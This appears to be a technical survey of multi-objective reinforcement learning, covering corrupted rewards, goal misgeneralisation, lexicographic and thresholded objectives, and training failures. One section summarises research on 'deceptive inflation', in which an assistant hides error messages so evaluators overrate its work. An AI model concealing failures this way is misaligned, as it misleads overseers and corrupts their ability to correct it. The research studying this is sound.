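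A corrupted reward signal can cause large losses even under plausible restrictions. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made some states safe from corruption, that only a few of the others are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can go anywhere and stay there. In some problems that meet these assumptions, an agent that maximises the observed reward still loses 1 − 1/n of the maximum reward per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states, so with ten risky states it loses 90%. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one can lose just as much, because it cannot tell from its observations which states are corrupt. Labelling a corrupted signal "true goal" and making it a separate objective would not solve this problem.

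The difficulty arises because the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If it can also observe that reward from other states, it can compare the observations. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can then learn all the true rewards if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states (at least five when q is 2), where it takes the majority answer.

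For the cleaning robot, this might mean receiving the supervisor's verdict on the kitchen in several rooms. That would help if one room interfered with the robot's receiver, but not if the supervisor mistook the mat for clean floor, because every copy of her verdict would repeat the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such human misjudgements call for different assumptions.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

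People may misjudge an agent because they cannot see everything it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training language models. Evaluators compare pairs of attempts, and the training system infers a reward from their choices. The evaluator in the model sees an observation o, forms beliefs about what happened, and tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected return. If the system assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it learns to value an attempt s at

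G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

where o is what the evaluator sees of s, B(s′ | o) is the probability that the evaluator gives to history s′ after seeing o, and G(s′) is the true return of that history. Training then favours attempts that look good.

In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can hide error messages. If no error appears, the evaluator cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. Suppose an untouched system is worth 0, a failed installation is worth −5, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is untouched when no error appears. The evaluator then gives a log without errors an expected value of −1 and a visible failure a value of −5. Hiding the error therefore raises the assistant's score by 4 without improving the outcome.

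Lang and colleagues describe *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent makes evaluators overestimate its work more than they would under the truly optimal policy. They also describe *overjustification*, in which the agent sacrifices some performance on the true goal to make a good impression, for example by filling its output with needlessly detailed logs. They prove that if the state fully determines the observation, a policy that maximises G_obs but is not truly optimal must show at least one of the two. They also cite work by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues that found deceptive behaviour in language models whose evaluators had partial observations or limited time.

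They propose accounting for the evaluator's limited view when inferring the reward. In the example, the evaluator's choices show that a clean log is worth four points more than a visible error. If designers know the evaluator's 80% belief and know that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one, they can work out that an untouched system is worth 4 / 0.8 = 5 points more than a failure, and hiding the error then gains nothing. If they don't know how bad a hidden failure is, they have one equation with two unknowns.

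Lang and colleagues find the same pattern in general. Even when the evaluator's beliefs are known perfectly, the feedback sometimes determines the return up to a constant and sometimes leaves enough ambiguity for an arbitrarily bad policy to look optimal. Their experiments suggest that modelling the evaluator's view can improve performance, but they regard these as a proof of concept. Designers would also have to find out what evaluators believe, which is itself hard.

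### A true goal known only from demonstrations

People may be able to demonstrate the true goal even when nobody can score it. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example using Pac-Man. The agent's reward was a vector with one hidden component. The agent could observe the game score, which included 200 points for each ghost eaten, but had to learn from demonstrations not to eat ghosts.

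The researchers generated 100 demonstrations with an agent they had trained using a penalty of 1,000 points for each ghost eaten, and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They then used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. The reward they found put by far its largest weight, a negative one, on eating ghosts.

One policy trained on the inferred reward and another on the game score. The first averaged 1,269 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, while the second averaged 1,676 points. A third component chose between the two policies at each step. It learned from a weighted sum of the rewards, with weight λ on the inferred reward. When λ was 0.215 or less, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate values of λ, the agent played for points until it ate a capsule that made ghosts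 edible, then used the inferred-reward policy, which rarely ate them, until the effect wore off.

This shows that an agent can recover a hidden objective from examples, but the conditions were favourable. The demonstrations came from an agent trained on an explicit version of the hidden rule, and inverse reinforcement learning used only four features, including the number of ghosts eaten. A cleaning robot might watch a supervisor mop for weeks without learning that mats are forbidden if "messes covered" is not among its features.

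### A visible reward that rarely disagrees with the proxy

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when it sees every true-goal reward, if the same behaviour serves both the proxy and the true goal in almost every training situation. The result is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined which goals agents adopt in such cases. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes. A reward for reaching a red cross does not show whether colour or shape matters. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and preferences learned early in training persisted after later training on a different goal.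 The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose in about 90% of held-out pairs.

One remedy is to train more often on situations where the proxy and the true goal disagree. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a mouse whose true goal is to find cheese. In training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a good proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may produce that mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, that mouse may score nothing.

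The alternative is to minimise the largest regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose mazes with the cheese far from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in. A perfect policy then has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that has at most ε regret in any maze.

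They compared ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes with two regret-based methods. One replays the mazes with the highest estimated regret, and the other also makes small changes to mazes to create new ones. Besides the corner task, they used a task with cheese and a dish, and another in which the agent collected keys to open chests. In the corner and chest tasks, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until the proxy and true goal disagreed in about 10% of training mazes. In the dish task, disagreement in about 1% was enough to prevent this.

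The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1% in the corner task. The one that altered mazes succeeded in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to 0.001%, when it was given the maximum return for each maze. In the chest task, it did worse than ordinary training when it estimated that maximum from experience.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also requires a reliable true-goal reward in situations where the goals conflict. The cleaning robot's adversary could propose an office full of spills and mats, but if nobody looks under the mats, a robot that covers every spill with a mat will appear to have no regret.

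## How do weighted sums and orderings choose, and can one imitate the other?

Suppose the agent sees both rewards at every step. For example, a tutoring program takes each pupil through one course of lessons. The true goal is learning, which the designers measure by the number of topics the pupil masters. The proxy is the number of lessons the pupil rates as enjoyable. The program can fill the course with games, fill it with exercises, or alternate between the two and lose some time at each switch. For simplicity, every pupil on a given course gets the same results.

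| Course | True goal (topics mastered) | Proxy (lessons enjoyed) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 0 | 10 |
| Alternating | 6 | 3 |
| Exercises | 10 | 0 |

None of these courses dominates another, so the choice depends on the rule. Let V₁ be a policy's expected true-goal return and V₂ its expected proxy return.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, gives each policy the score

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

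and picks the policy with the highest score. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so w₂ can be 1 and w₁ can be a single number w, which says how many enjoyed lessons one topic is worth. Games then score 10, alternating scores 6w + 3 and exercises score 10w. Alternating beats games only if w is above 7/6, and it beats exercises only if w is below 3/4. No number satisfies both conditions, so no weight selects the alternating course. The program uses games at every weight below 1 and exercises at every weight above 1.

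*gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lists three practical consequences of this limitation: the agent's behaviour may be suboptimal for the preferences it is meant to serve, balanced solutions may never be found, and a small change in the weights can change the policy drastically. Here, raising w from 0.99 to 1.01 increases the number of topics pupils master from zero to ten.

The reason is geometric. If the policies are points on a chart, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching a point. The line then touches only the outer edge of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. The alternating course lies inside that edge, because its returns add up to 9, while returns on the line between the other two courses add up to 10. The cleaning robot that removed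 three messes and covered four lies exactly on the line between its neighbours, so equal weights produce a tie and no weights make it the sole winner.

### Orderings, thresholds and constraints

Under a lexicographic ordering, policy π beats policy π′ if

V₁(π) > V₁(π′), or V₁(π) = V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

This selects exercises, and would do so even if the alternative were a course with 9.99 topics and nine enjoyed lessons, because the proxy affects the choice only when the true-goal returns are exactly equal.

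A thresholded lexicographic ordering replaces V₁ in this comparison with

min(V₁, c)

where c is the level at which the true goal stops counting. With c = 6, alternating and exercises both count as 6, games count as 0, and the proxy breaks the tie in favour of alternating. Policies below the threshold still compete on how close they come to it.

Slack sets the level relative to the best available policy. The rule keeps every policy with

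V₁(π) ≥ max V₁ − σ

and picks the one with the highest proxy return. A slack σ of 4 also selects alternating. The two rules come apart if a better exercise course raises the maximum to 12 topics, because the slack then excludes alternating while the threshold of 6 still admits it. Slack has to be measured from the best policy. If any two courses within four topics of each other counted as tied, courses with 10, 6 and 2 topics and rising enjoyment would form a cycle. The second would beat the first, the third would beat the second, and the first would beat the third.

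A constrained method maximises V₂ subject to V₁ ≥ c. It makes the same choice as the thresholded ordering whenever some policy reaches c, but has no solution when none does. The usual way to solve such a problem is to add a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a price on falling short:

L(π, λ) = V₂(π) + λ(V₁(π) − c), with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L while it adjusts the multiplier λ, raising λ when the policy misses the limit and lowering it when the policy more than meets it. At any fixed λ, the term −λc is the same for every policy, so the agent is maximising a weighted sum with weight λ on the true goal. Adjusting λ alone therefore cannot lead it to the alternating course. At λ = 1 and c = 6, games and exercises both score 4 and alternating scores 3. At a lower λ the agent chooses games, and at a higher λ it chooses exercises.

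Non-linear scalarisations are a middle ground. They still produce a single number, but the value of an extra point depends on how much of each objective the agent already has. The *Chebyshev* function measures the distance from a reference point r, often an ideal result:

−maxᵢ wᵢ |rᵢ − Vᵢ|

With r = (10, 10) and both weights at 1, games and exercises score −10 and alternating scores −7. If the proxy's weight stays at 1, any true-goal weight between 0.7 and 2.5 selects alternating. The function's weakness is that only the largest gap counts, so it would rate a course with returns of (7, 3) no higher than one with (6, 3). *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez) uses a version that also subtracts a small multiple of the sum of the weighted gaps, which rates (7, 3) higher.

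*Soft maximin* is a smoothed version of maximin, which judges a policy by its lowest score. One common form is

−(1/k) ln Σ e^(−kVᵢ)

The result is close to the lowest entry when k is large, and the ranking of policies is almost the same as an unweighted sum's when k is small. At k = 1, alternating scores 2.95, while games and exercises score about 0. At k = 0.01, games and exercises both beat alternating. Unlike an ordering, neither function gives the true goal strict priority, since a large enough change in the proxy can outweigh a small one in the true goal.

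### Averages and single episodes

The program could also choose a course at random for each pupil. If it gives games to 40% of pupils and exercises to 60%, its average return is

0.4 × (0, 10) + 0.6 × (10, 0) = (6, 4)

On average, pupils under this mixture master as many topics as pupils on the alternating course and enjoy one more lesson. But 40% of them master no topics, while every pupil on the alternating course masters six.

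Which policy is better therefore depends on when the designer applies the rule. Let G be the vector return of a single episode and u the utility function, meaning the rule that turns a vector into a number. The two options are

utility of the average: u(E[G])

average of the utility: E[u(G)]

Papers usually call the first SER (scalarised expected returns) and the second ESR (expected scalarised returns). They always agree for a weighted sum, because adding before or after averaging gives the same result, but they differ for a threshold such as u = min(G₁, 6). Under SER, the utility of the mixture's average is 6, which ties with alternating, and the mixture wins on the proxy. Under ESR, the mixture's average utility is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so alternating wins.

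*Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) gives an example of each. A commuter who takes a route every day cares about average travel time over months, so the utility of the average is appropriate. A patient may have only one chance to choose a treatment, so the average of the utility fits better. A pupil who takes a course once is like the patient, while a robot that cleans the same office every night is more like the commuter, at least if one dirty night does no lasting harm.

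The table shows what each rule selects from the three courses alone, and what it selects when mixtures are allowed and the rule applies to averages.

| Rule | Three courses only | Mixtures, judged on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.9 | Games | Games |
| Weighted sum, w = 1.1 | Exercises | Exercises |
| Lexicographic ordering | Exercises | Exercises |
| Threshold of 6, slack of 4 or constraint of 6 | Alternating | 40% games, 60% exercises |
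| Chebyshev (equal weights) or soft maximin (k = 1) | Alternating | Half games, half exercises |

Mixtures fill the dent in the chart, so the convex-hull limit matters less to a designer who cares only about averages. Rodriguez-Soto cites a proof by Lu and colleagues that the Pareto front is convex when agents may randomise, and that solving a series of single-reward problems is then enough to find the best policy for any utility that rewards improvement on every objective, if a best policy exists. The Lagrange multiplier also relies on mixing. At λ = 1 the agent is indifferent between games and exercises, and the limit of 6 determines the proportions. The convex-hull limit is still serious when every episode must be acceptable or the agent must behave predictably.

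Applying a non-linear rule to averages can leave an agent with no best policy. In one of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between an action worth (1, 0) and one worth (0, 1), and the utility is V₁/2 + V₂, plus a bonus of 1 if V₁ is above zero. A designer might write this to favour the second objective without neglecting the first completely. An agent that takes the first action with probability p scores 2 − p/2 if p is above zero, and 1 if p is exactly zero. Halving any positive p raises the score, so there is no best policy, and each improvement brings V₁ closer to zero. Rodriguez-Soto proves that a continuous utility function applied to averages always has a best policy from a given starting state. The thresholded ordering also has one, because reaching the threshold exactly is enough.

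The best plan can also change partway through an episode. Rodriguez-Soto describes an agent that first receives (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The agent scores outcomes using a Chebyshev function with reference point (3.5, 20) and weights of 1 and 1/19. Measured from the start, the totals are (3, 20) and (4, 1), which score −0.5 and −1, so the first option is better. Measured from the second state, the options score −1.5 and −1, so the second option is better. An agent that ignores what it has already earned will therefore abandon the plan that was best at the start, which never happens with a weighted sum.

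### A weight large enough to match an ordering

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on the true goal selects the same policy as a lexicographic ordering. Let P be the range of the proxy, from the lowest return that any policy gets to the highest. Let δ be the smallest gap in true-goal return between any two policies that differ on it, counting only policies that do not randomise. Compared with the best policy on the true goal, an inferior one loses at least wδ in the weighted sum and gains at most P from the proxy. It therefore cannot win if

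w > P / δ

Policies that tie for the best true-goal return differ only on the proxy, so the sum picks the one with the highest proxy return, as the ordering does. If the proxy's range is 10 and the smallest gap in true-goal return is 0.01, any weight above 1,000 on the true goal is enough. In the tutoring example, the range is 10 and the smallest gap is 4, so any weight above 2.5 is enough, though any weight above 1 already selects exercises. Randomising doesn't change the result, because a policy that follows an inferior plan 1% of the time suffers 1% of the true-goal loss and gets at most 1% of the proxy gain.

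This greatly weakens the claim that only an ordering can put the true goal first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defends lexicographic objectives but acknowledges that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. However, designers rarely know δ before they have solved the task, and it can shrink when the task changes, so the weights may need adjusting, while an ordering does not.

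A large weight also reproduces only the strict ordering, not the thresholded one, because no weight selects the alternating course. Skalse and Abate point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any policy that uses neither randomness nor memory, some single reward makes that policy optimal. The designers could therefore reward the program directly for alternating, but only if they already knew that alternating was the right answer.

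### Ranking every policy

Training seldom finds the best policy in a complex task, so it matters how a rule ranks imperfect ones. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare the policy rankings that 17 ways of specifying objectives can express in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that when an agent can't reach the optimum, an objective that ranks policies correctly is more likely to provide a useful training signal than one that merely has the right optimum.

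Rodriguez-Soto proves that if a preference is complete and transitive, and has a best policy in every state, then some utility function has exactly the same best policies. Lexicographic orderings meet these conditions. But the function in the proof gives every other policy a utility of zero, so an agent training on it would have no reason to prefer a nearly optimal policy to a very bad one.

Weighted sums do better than this, but they still get some comparisons wrong. Rodriguez-Soto uses a task with three actions, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The sum 10V₁ + V₂ selects the third action, as the ordering does. But a policy that takes the third action 95% of the time and the second action otherwise has an average return of (0.95, 1). Its weighted sum is 10.5, while always taking the first action gets 10. The ordering ranks the first action higher, because 1 is more than 0.95. Raising the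 weight to 1,000 corrects this comparison, but a policy with an average return of (0.9995, 1) still gets 1,000.5, compared with 1,000 for the first action. For any weight, some mixture of the second and third actions comes close enough to the first action on the true goal to get a higher sum.

A cleverer function would not help. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no function that gives each option a single number can represent a lexicographic ordering over a continuous range of options. His argument works in this task with only two rewards:

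1. For every true-goal return t above 0 and up to 1, mixtures of the three actions can produce any proxy return from 1 − t to 1.
2. Suppose a function U ranks all these policies correctly. At each t, it must give (t, 1) a higher number than (t, 1 − t), so there is an interval between the two numbers.
3. If t is larger than s, every policy at t ranks above every policy at s. The interval for t therefore lies entirely above the interval for s.
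4. Every interval contains at least one fraction, and because the intervals do not overlap, each value of t has a different fraction.
5. All the fractions can be arranged in a numbered list, but the values of t between 0 and 1 can't. There are not enough fractions, so U cannot exist.

The argument requires a continuum of policies. With a finite list, a designer can number the policies from worst to best, and a weight above P/δ will also rank them all correctly. But if agents may randomise among actions, even a task with three actions has a continuum of policies.

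Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can rank all policies in the same way as a multi-objective rule only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups. If a group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

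A Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce a lexicographic ordering of two rewards unless one of them rates all policies the same, or the two rank policies identically or in exactly opposite ways. It also cannot reproduce a constraint, except in a few trivial cases, such as when every policy satisfies the constraint. It can reproduce maximin only if one reward is always the lowest.

Skalse and Abate also examine rules that apply within an episode. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second averages 5.5. A standard way to express this caution is a utility that rises more slowly as the return grows, such as the logarithm of the return. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible histories identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, each return is a rescaled and shifted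 version of the other. Rewriting the reward therefore cannot turn the return into its logarithm. A designer can avoid this limit by tracking the total and giving the reward only at the end of the episode, but Debreu's argument still shows that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering of averages.

### The axiom that an ordering drops

Expected utility theory explains when a single number is enough. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of one number if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

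- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. In an example from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
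- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Lexicographic orderings drop continuity. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the other three axioms always amount to comparing expected vectors lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his theorem to agents that act over time. They add *memorylessness*, which says that past events do not affect preferences about what comes next, except that some events end the matter altogether. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

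u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

where r(e) is a vector reward. Γ(e) takes the place of the discount factor. It is a matrix that lets higher-priority entries affect lower ones but never the reverse, or zero if the event ends the matter. A further axiom about timing reduces it to the familiar single discount factor γ.

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many entries the vector needs, but Shakerinava and colleagues identify a case that needs exactly two, using an axiom they call *Safety First*. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe one. If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy all four standard axioms, the utility is (−1, 0) for the unsafe outcome and (0, u′) for a safe one, where u′ is an ordinary utility. The agent first compares the probabilities of staying safe, and considers u′ only if they are equal. Suppose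 the unsafe outcome is a leak of pupils' medical records. Continuity would require some chance of a leak to be small enough to accept in return for better lessons, which Safety First rules out.

Constraints on averages can violate more axioms than orderings do. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate independence as well as continuity, and the tutoring example does too. Suppose pupils must master at least six topics on average. Alternating meets this requirement and games do not, so alternating is preferred. Now mix each course with exercises, in the proportion 40% original course to 60% exercises. The alternating mixture averages (8.4, 1.2) and the games mixture averages (6, 4). Both meet the requirement, and the games mixture has the higher proxy return, so the preference reverses. A threshold applied to averages produces the same reversal.

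Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem with discounting in every entry always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. The best policy for a constrained problem, however, may have to randomise and may depend on where episodes are likely to start.

A threshold applied within each episode keeps independence. It compares the expected values of min(G₁, c) first and then of G₂, which fits Hausner's theorem. But it violates memorylessness, because the sixth topic a pupil masters is worth a full point and the seventh is worth nothing. The agent therefore has to track how many topics the pupil has mastered.

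### Can real objectives be traded off?

The main objection to strict priority is that people almost never want it. They drive to work although every trip carries a small risk of death. An agent that gave safety absolute priority would give up any amount of convenience to reduce a one-in-a-billion risk even slightly. Since nearly every action changes the risk a little, options would hardly ever tie exactly on safety, so the second objective would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

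Designers can partly answer this objection by giving the true goal priority only up to a threshold, such as a pass mark or a legal limit, and letting the proxy decide beyond it. With a threshold of 6, the tutoring program would no longer give up nine enjoyed lessons to raise the number of topics from 9.99 to 10. However, it would still choose a course with returns of (6, 0) over one with (5.99, 10). This may be what the designers want if 6 is a pass mark, but if it is a rough guess, the same objection applies at the threshold.

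A threshold also implies a rate of exchange, even if nobody states one. For mixtures judged on averages, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 changes the best result from (6, 4) to (5, 5), so giving up one topic gains one enjoyed lesson. This rate of 1 is the Lagrange multiplier. The designers still make a trade-off, but they set it by choosing a level of learning instead of a rate. This is easier to justify when they know what level is acceptable but not how many enjoyed lessons a topic is worth. If they know the rate but have no particular level in mind, a weighted sum expresses their preferences more accurately.

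## How are ordering-based agents trained, and what goes wrong in training?

In the tutoring example, the designers knew the return of every course before choosing one. An agent in training has to estimate returns from experience, and it chooses one action at a time instead of a whole policy. Both differences cause problems for orderings, especially those with a threshold or slack.

### A value table for each objective

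Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This works because the best achievable values satisfy the *Bellman equation*: the value of an action equals its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. An agent that takes the best action in each state therefore follows the best policy overall.

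Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári adapted the method to ordered objectives in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the resulting algorithm, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. With the true goal ranked above the proxy, it works as follows:

1. The agent keeps one table, Q₁, for the true goal and another, Q₂, for the proxy.
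2. In each state, it keeps the actions with the highest clipped value min(Q₁, c), where c is the threshold. Every action that reaches c survives.
3. Among the survivors, it takes the action with the highest Q₂. Occasionally it takes a random action instead, in order to explore.
4. It updates both tables, clipping the new true-goal value at c. For the proxy, the maximum covers only the actions that would survive step 2 in the next state, since the agent will not be free to take the others.

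Li and Czarnecki replaced the threshold with a slack, δ, in a 2019 version for urban driving. Their agent stores unclipped values and keeps every action whose true-goal value is within δ of the best value in that state. They made the change partly because clipping adds bias when a neural network estimates the values.

### Why an agent may never reach its goal

With a threshold, the best action can depend on what has already happened, in which case the Bellman equation may fail. Suppose the tutoring program needs its pupil to master six topics, and the pupil has mastered five. The final lesson can be an enjoyable one that teaches one more topic or a dull one that teaches three. The enjoyable lesson is the right choice because it is enough to reach six. But the table contains only future topics, so the agent compares 1 with 3, finds both below the threshold, and picks the dull lesson. Tercan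 and Prabhu credit Vamplew's group with identifying this failure in 2011.

The usual remedy is to let the agent remember what it has earned. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general algorithm that applies the rule to

P + γᵗ Q(s, a)

where P is the vector of discounted rewards so far and t is the number of steps taken. The agent has to learn separate values for each combination of state, P and t. Time matters because an agent may reach the same state with the same total sooner or later, and discounting then gives future rewards a different weight. The remedy makes the tables much larger.

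An agent with this memory can still fail for another reason. In a small maze from Tercan and Prabhu, the goal is two steps away, but the tile in between carries a penalty. A four-step detour avoids it. The first objective is to reach the goal, and the second is to avoid penalties. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9 on the first objective and the detour about 0.73.

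Only the final step into the goal reaches the threshold of 1. Everywhere else, the agent considers only the first objective, so it walks straight over the penalty tile.

Lowering the threshold to 0.72 permits the detour, but it also lets the agent waste time. After the first step of the detour, moving on is worth 0.81, while bumping into the wall is worth 0.73. Both actions pass the threshold and avoid penalties, so the agent has no reason to prefer moving on. The value of 0.73 is correct only if the agent heads for the goal after the bump. But the agent faces the same choice on the next step, so it may bump into the wall forever.

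Slack also fails, because it must be below 0.1 for the agent to take the last step into the goal and at least 0.171 to permit the detour at the start. Tercan and Prabhu show that no slack meets both requirements unless γ is below about 0.62, but designers usually set γ close to 1.

A further problem appears in a longer maze with four rows of penalty tiles, where each row takes two extra steps to avoid. A sensible agent might avoid the first and last rows, where the penalties are high, and cross the two milder rows in between. Values rise as the agent approaches the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit the first detour permits all the later ones. With slack, the last detour is instead the hardest to permit, because discounting makes an early detour reduce the value less than a late one. Enough slack for the last detour therefore also permits the others.

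Tercan and Prabhu tried updating the tables with the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. This should have corrected the false assumption about later behaviour, but the policy oscillated constantly in their experiments.

### Errors in the estimates

An agent with a strict ordering uses the proxy only to break ties on the true goal, and noisy estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose two actions are both worth 10 on the true goal, but the agent's current estimates are 10.01 and 9.99. The agent takes the first action even if the second is far better on the proxy, and a few more observations may reverse the choice.

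Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use slack to deal with this. Their value-based algorithm starts with all the actions in a state. For each objective in turn, it drops those that fall short of the best remaining action by more than the slack, and then it picks at random from what is left. They prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

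- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Either later rewards are discounted or every episode is certain to end.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed.
- The slack is above zero but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in the same state, on any objective.

Taken literally, the last condition rules out exact ties, so the proxy would never affect the agent's choice. The intended limit is presumably the smallest non-zero difference. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that designers generally cannot know the limit in advance.

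They also prove a weaker result for any amount of slack τ. In the long run, the policy falls short of the best true-goal return by at most

τ / (1 − γ)

With a slack of 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the agent can lose up to 10 points on the first objective, because it may give up 0.1 at every step. The same limit applies to the second objective, measured against the lexicographically optimal policy. There is no such guarantee for a third objective or any below it.

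Choosing the slack is therefore a compromise. Suppose the errors in two estimates are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a slack of 0.1, the agent mistakes a true tie for a difference about 48% of the time. A slack of 0.3 reduces this to about 3%, but at γ = 0.99 it allows a loss of up to 30 points. The slack could shrink as the estimates improve, but Skalse and colleagues warn that if it shrinks faster than the errors, the agent may keep mistaking ties for differences. The errors are larger when the agent rarely sees the true-goal reward.

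Q-learning also makes systematic errors, because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 5.5 on the true goal, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate will then average about 6.3. If the threshold is 6, the agent may treat the true goal as satisfied and turn to the proxy, although no action is worth that much. With a single reward, overestimation does little harm if it raises the estimates for all the options equally. Vamplew and colleagues therefore argue that it may be even more damaging with several objectives than with one.

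Double Q-learning is a standard defence against overestimating the value of actions. The agent keeps two tables for each objective, chooses the best action with one and reads that action's value from the other, so an error that makes an action look best in the first table doesn't also inflate the value read from the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a lexicographic version converges under the same five conditions.

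All of these table-based methods compare actions one by one, which is impossible when an action is, say, a continuous set of forces on a robot's joints. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, extend slack to such tasks by giving every forbidden action a value of minus infinity. For two objectives, the combined value is

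Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a)

where c(s, a) is 1 if the action is within the slack on the first objective and 0 if it is not. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 is minus infinity, permitted actions keep their second-objective value and no amount of proxy reward can rescue the others. The agent learns the first objective alone, and then the second using only permitted actions.

This method turns an ordering with slack into a single reward. It does not contradict Skalse and Abate's proof that an ordinary Markov reward can almost never represent such an ordering, because this reward depends on values the agent has to learn first, so the designer cannot write it down beforehand. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, object that the method can fail when the objectives' values differ in scale, and that it relies on a grid search that takes a lot of computation.

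### Random outcomes

An agent can choose well in each state and still get the wrong average. Suppose a courier robot's trip has two legs, and its designers want at least 85% of parcels to arrive. On either leg, the fast route loses one parcel in ten, and losing the parcel ends the trip. The fast route saves 20 minutes on the first leg and 5 on the second.

| First leg | Second leg | Parcels delivered | Average minutes saved |
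|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 100% | 0 |
| Slow | Fast | 90% | 5 |
| Fast | Slow | 90% | 20 |
| Fast | Fast | 81% | 24.5 |

The best policy that meets the target is to go fast on the first leg and slow on the second. But at the start of the second leg, the fast route still has a 90% chance of delivery, so an agent with a threshold of 85% takes it. Because the agent expects to do this, it goes slow on the first leg, since going fast on both would deliver only 81% of parcels. It saves 5 minutes instead of 20.

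Remembering past rewards doesn't help, because a parcel that survives the first leg has the same chances on the second, however risky the first was. A weighted sum does find the best policy here, for any weight that makes a delivered parcel worth between 50 and 200 minutes.

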